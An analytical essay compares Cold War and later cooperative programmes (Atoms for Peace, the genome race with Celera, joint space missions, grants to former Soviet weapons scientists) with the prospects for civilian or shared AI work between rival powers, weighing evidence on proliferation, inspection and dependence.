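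The programme was also part of the Cold War. Peter Lavoy writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (2003) that American officials feared a Soviet propaganda victory if Moscow offered civilian help first. They especially wanted to please India, which belonged to neither bloc. Washington gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, three-quarters of it for a power station at Tarapur.

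The arms race didn't slow down. Two months before his speech, Eisenhower had approved a strategy that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, and the American stockpile grew from 1,005 warheads to more than 20,000 during his eight years in office.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under lax safeguards and that used American heavy water, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India had promised in 1956 to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes (US diplomatic cable, Schneider 1974), but Indian officials had insisted for years that these could include an explosion. The United States told them in 1970 that it disagreed, but the reactor had already been running for a decade.

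The physicist Isidor Rabi, who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1955 that without effective controls even India would start making weapons once it had plutonium.

### Did civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb?

Weiss (2003), in *Atoms for Peace*, considers it settled that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Lavoy agrees that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American help to military uses, but adds that the programme also produced the IAEA and the idea of safeguards. These later helped to stop similar diversions in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan.

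In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists raised the risk. In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he found that each extra agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 11%. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it started its programme. If the increases compound, the eight added agreements multiplied its yearly risk by about 2.3.

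In a typical year, only about one in 500 countries without a nuclear power programme started to pursue weapons (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). An 11% increase would raise that risk from 0.20% to 0.22%. In Fuhrmann's dissertation, having a military rival raised the risk almost tenfold, so it mattered far more than one more agreement.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government already considering weapons has a reason to seek civilian help, and Fuhrmann found that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. The political scientist Philipp Bleek ran similar tests and found no support for Fuhrmann's claim, as Hymans (2011) reports in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. In some of Bleek's models, countries with more civilian help were less likely to acquire the bomb. Bleek suspected he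 had left out some other factor.

Hymans thinks foreign nuclear aid could hinder a country's weapons programme. Yugoslavia received generous nuclear aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe when controls were minimal, yet its nuclear programme collapsed. Its scientists had contacts abroad, so they could argue with the government or leave the country instead of devoting years to a secret project. Hymans accepts that aid strengthened weapons programmes elsewhere.

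Miller raises a different objection. Each year, 0.51% of countries that were building or running power reactors started weapons programmes, compared with 0.20% of other countries. But the countries with reactors were also richer and more industrial, and once he allowed for that, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. He suggests that a power programme attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and gives a government more to lose from sanctions, because most countries import their reactor fuel. Since 1954, 17 countries have sought the bomb. Four of the nine with power programmes got it, as did three of the eight without.

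This doesn't refute Fuhrmann, because Miller counted only power reactors and India took its plutonium from a research reactor. Both researchers also had few weapons programmes to study. Civilian aid probably made the bomb easier to build for a few governments that already had reasons to want it, but did little to make other governments want it.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion public effort to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it in three years for $200–300 million. Celera planned to sell access to its data and to patent some of the genes it found.

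The public project sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, more than doubled its contribution to £205 million so that its laboratory could read a third of the genome. In October the project's American leaders moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. Five months later they brought the draft forward to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House that June, and the public project finished in April 2003.

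The hurry reduced the quality of the first version. The public draft covered about 90% of the part of the genome that holds most of the genes and had around 150,000 gaps. Scientists needed almost three more years to reduce the gaps to a few hundred. Those gaps hurt nobody and anyone could correct them later, but a developer that releases a dangerous AI model too early may be unable to undo the harm.

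Celera's supporters say it forced a slow bureaucracy to hurry. Leaders of the public project reply that faster machines were arriving anyway. The project published its data every day, and in 2002 its leaders argued that Celera had relied on that data too heavily to count as an independent success. Celera's scientists disputed this. Celera's business didn't last, because few customers would keep paying for what the public project gave away. In 2005 the company put its own data in the public domain.

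Celera held rights over the genes it sequenced first, but only until the public project sequenced them too, which took up to two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this accident of timing to compare Celera's genes with those that had always been public. She estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20–30%, and that the reduction persisted after the rights had ended.

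Celera may have reached less promising genes first, although Williams got similar results when she compared the genes in several ways. In a 2019 study, however, she and the economist Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had little effect on later research. Celera had instead restricted access to its data through contracts, so the terms of access may matter more than whether somebody owns the discovery.

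### From the Moon race to a shared space station

The Apollo programme cost the United States about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4% in the mid-1960s. NASA was a civilian agency, but Apollo's aim was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. Both countries had launched their first astronauts on modified missiles.

In September 1963 President Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He told NASA in November to prepare proposals, but he was killed ten days later, and Congress barred NASA from paying for a joint landing without congressional consent. Historians still disagree about how serious he was. John Logsdon, a historian of Kennedy's space policy, thinks the offer was sincere, while others suspect that Kennedy mainly wanted a way out of his expensive promise to land Americans on the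 Moon. The son of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later said that his father had been warming to the idea.

The United States and the Soviet Union flew together in July 1975, when an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz for two days. The mission cost the United States about $250 million. President Nixon and the Soviet premier had agreed to it at a Moscow summit in May 1972, where the two governments also signed their first limits on nuclear arsenals. By then Americans had won the race to the Moon, and both governments wanted better relations for other reasons.

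The joint flight didn't protect those relations. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States let the space agreement lapse in 1982, and in 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence system based partly in space. Critics of Apollo-Soyuz therefore call it expensive theatre. Its defenders reply that engineers on both sides learned to work together and that Russian designers developed its docking system into the one American shuttles used to reach Russia's Mir station in 1995.

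The International Space Station also came after a political change. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million for flights to Mir and related work, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home. Russia had just agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India. The station has since cost its partners more than $100 billion.

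In both cases, cooperation mostly followed from an easing of the rivalry. But the International Space Station has been hard to abandon, because the Russian section provides most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit and the American section provides most of the electricity. Joint crews kept flying after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Sharing the station hasn't made either government more careful elsewhere. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter.

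### Grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons experts would sell their skills to Iran or North Korea. The governments set up programmes to create civilian jobs for these experts, as the Arms Control Association explains. Private donors helped Soviet science more generally. In 1992 the financier George Soros started the International Science Foundation with $100 million. It gave emergency grants of $500, more than many of the recipients earned in a year, to scientists who had published enough in good journals.

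These grants went to more than 28,000 scientists. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared people who narrowly qualified with people who narrowly missed out. The grants more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science. The effects lasted, unlike those of the American health grants that Myers studied, which faded within five years. Ganguli's explanation is that an extra dollar achieves more when science has very little money. In a study of Russian science, Dezhina and Loren Graham discuss an estimate that foreigners were paying for about half of the country's basic research in 1995.

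Soros's foundation chose people by their publications, so Ganguli's results don't show whether grants keep weapons experts away from hostile governments. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in 1992 to do that. The center, based in Moscow, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research and spent over $800 million in about two decades.

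Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to look for signs that such programmes worked. In the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they report that 21% would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing to work in those countries, while Russian grants made no such difference.

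This is weaker evidence than Ganguli's. Scientists who won Western grants may already have felt closer to the West, and only about 70 people had applied and failed, which is the most natural comparison group. Ball and Gerber also measured what people said they would consider, not what they did. And a large reduction may not be enough. In a group of 10,000 scientists, 21% is 2,100 people, and halving that would still leave 1,050. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union American bomb secrets, could do serious damage.

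About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to a Pentagon adviser cited in *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, but nobody knows how many moved to countries suspected of seeking such weapons. Experts could also pass on their knowledge without leaving. In 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000).

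Critics also say much of the money went to the wrong people. In 2008 congressional auditors examined 97 projects in a similar programme run by the US Energy Department and found that more than half of the scientists had never claimed weapons experience. Supporters can reply that a laboratory needs its other staff too, and that no large exodus of weapons scientists is known to have happened.

The good relations behind these programmes didn't last. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russian institutes have lost most of their Western partners, along with equipment and software, according to The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working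 in Isolation* (2024).

### How AI compares

Civilian or shared work was safest when outsiders could inspect it and tell it apart from military work. It was easiest to arrange when the rivals already wanted better relations. Civilian or shared AI work is hard to inspect and hard to tell apart from military work, and the rivals in AI show little interest in better relations.

| Case | Could outsiders tell civilian from military work? | Could they inspect it? | Had the rivalry cooled? |
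|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace | Only partly, since one reactor could serve both | Yes, but the early inspections were loose | No |
| Human genome | Yes, as the data had little direct military use | Yes for the public data, less so for Celera's | No |
| Joint space missions | Yes for a crewed spacecraft, less so for its rocket | Yes for shared equipment, no for military launches | Yes |
| Soviet scientists | Yes for a project, no for a person's skills | Yes for laboratories and accounts, no for private contacts | Yes |
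| AI | Yes for some narrow tools, no for general-purpose models | Partly for data centres, hardly at all for what they run | No |

### Telling civilian AI from military AI

Power stations typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb needs about 90%. A country that can make reactor fuel is well on the way to bomb material, as Fuhrmann notes, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level. General-purpose AI has no equivalent measure, and a health ministry can switch a model from summarising patients' records to summarising intercepted messages by changing its instructions. India needed a reactor, a plant to extract the plutonium and years of work to make a similar change from civilian to military use.

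Narrow tools such as X-ray software are more like the public genome data than like a reactor, so donors who worry about repeating Atoms for Peace can share them fairly freely. Skills are harder to control. Fuhrmann found that even training scientists raised the risk of nuclear proliferation, and an engineer who learns to adapt AI models for hospitals can also adapt them for an army.

### Inspecting AI that companies own

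Large data centres are easy to find because they use enormous amounts of power and a few companies make nearly all the best chips. An inspector could count those chips much as the IAEA counts fuel rods, but the count wouldn't show what the chips were being used for. A finished model is also a file, so a country could copy it without creating the shortfall that removing uranium from a store would.

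Private ownership makes this harder. Eisenhower could offer uranium and open American laboratories because his government controlled them, as the Soviet state did its own. Today a president who wanted to share a frontier model with China, or let Chinese inspectors examine it, would need the developer's agreement or a law to compel it. The developer would also fear losing its methods to American rivals. The closest precedent is Celera, whose work the public project duplicated in the open. That worked because the public side had about ten times as much money. In AI, by contrast, the largest technology companies spend far more on computing than public programmes in the United States and Europe do.

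Dependence on foreign suppliers could make up for some of this. Miller argues that countries with nuclear power followed nonproliferation rules partly because they needed imported fuel. When he wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Even fewer make advanced AI chips, so a country that breaks an agreement could lose access to new ones. But a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, whereas a country can keep using its existing chips and models for years.

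### A rivalry that is still growing

The joint space missions and the grants to Soviet scientists began after relations had improved, so they are poor evidence that similar projects would calm a rivalry that is still growing. Atoms for Peace and the genome project are better guides to AI because both went ahead during a contest. Neither calmed the contest, and nuclear aid became another way for the superpowers to compete. Studies that Miller cites suggest that suppliers competing for nuclear customers also relaxed their safety conditions, and American and Chinese sellers of AI could do the same. In genetics, more public money sped up the race.

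The race to sequence the human genome ended when scientists had read the whole sequence. AI development has no comparable endpoint, since each model can be followed by a better one. Better relations between the United States and China might not end the AI race either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers.

The space station suggests that cooperation can also survive bad relations when each side depends on something only the other can supply. In AI, the United States and China are moving away from such mutual dependence. The United States restricts the chips that China can buy, and China is paying its own companies to replace them.
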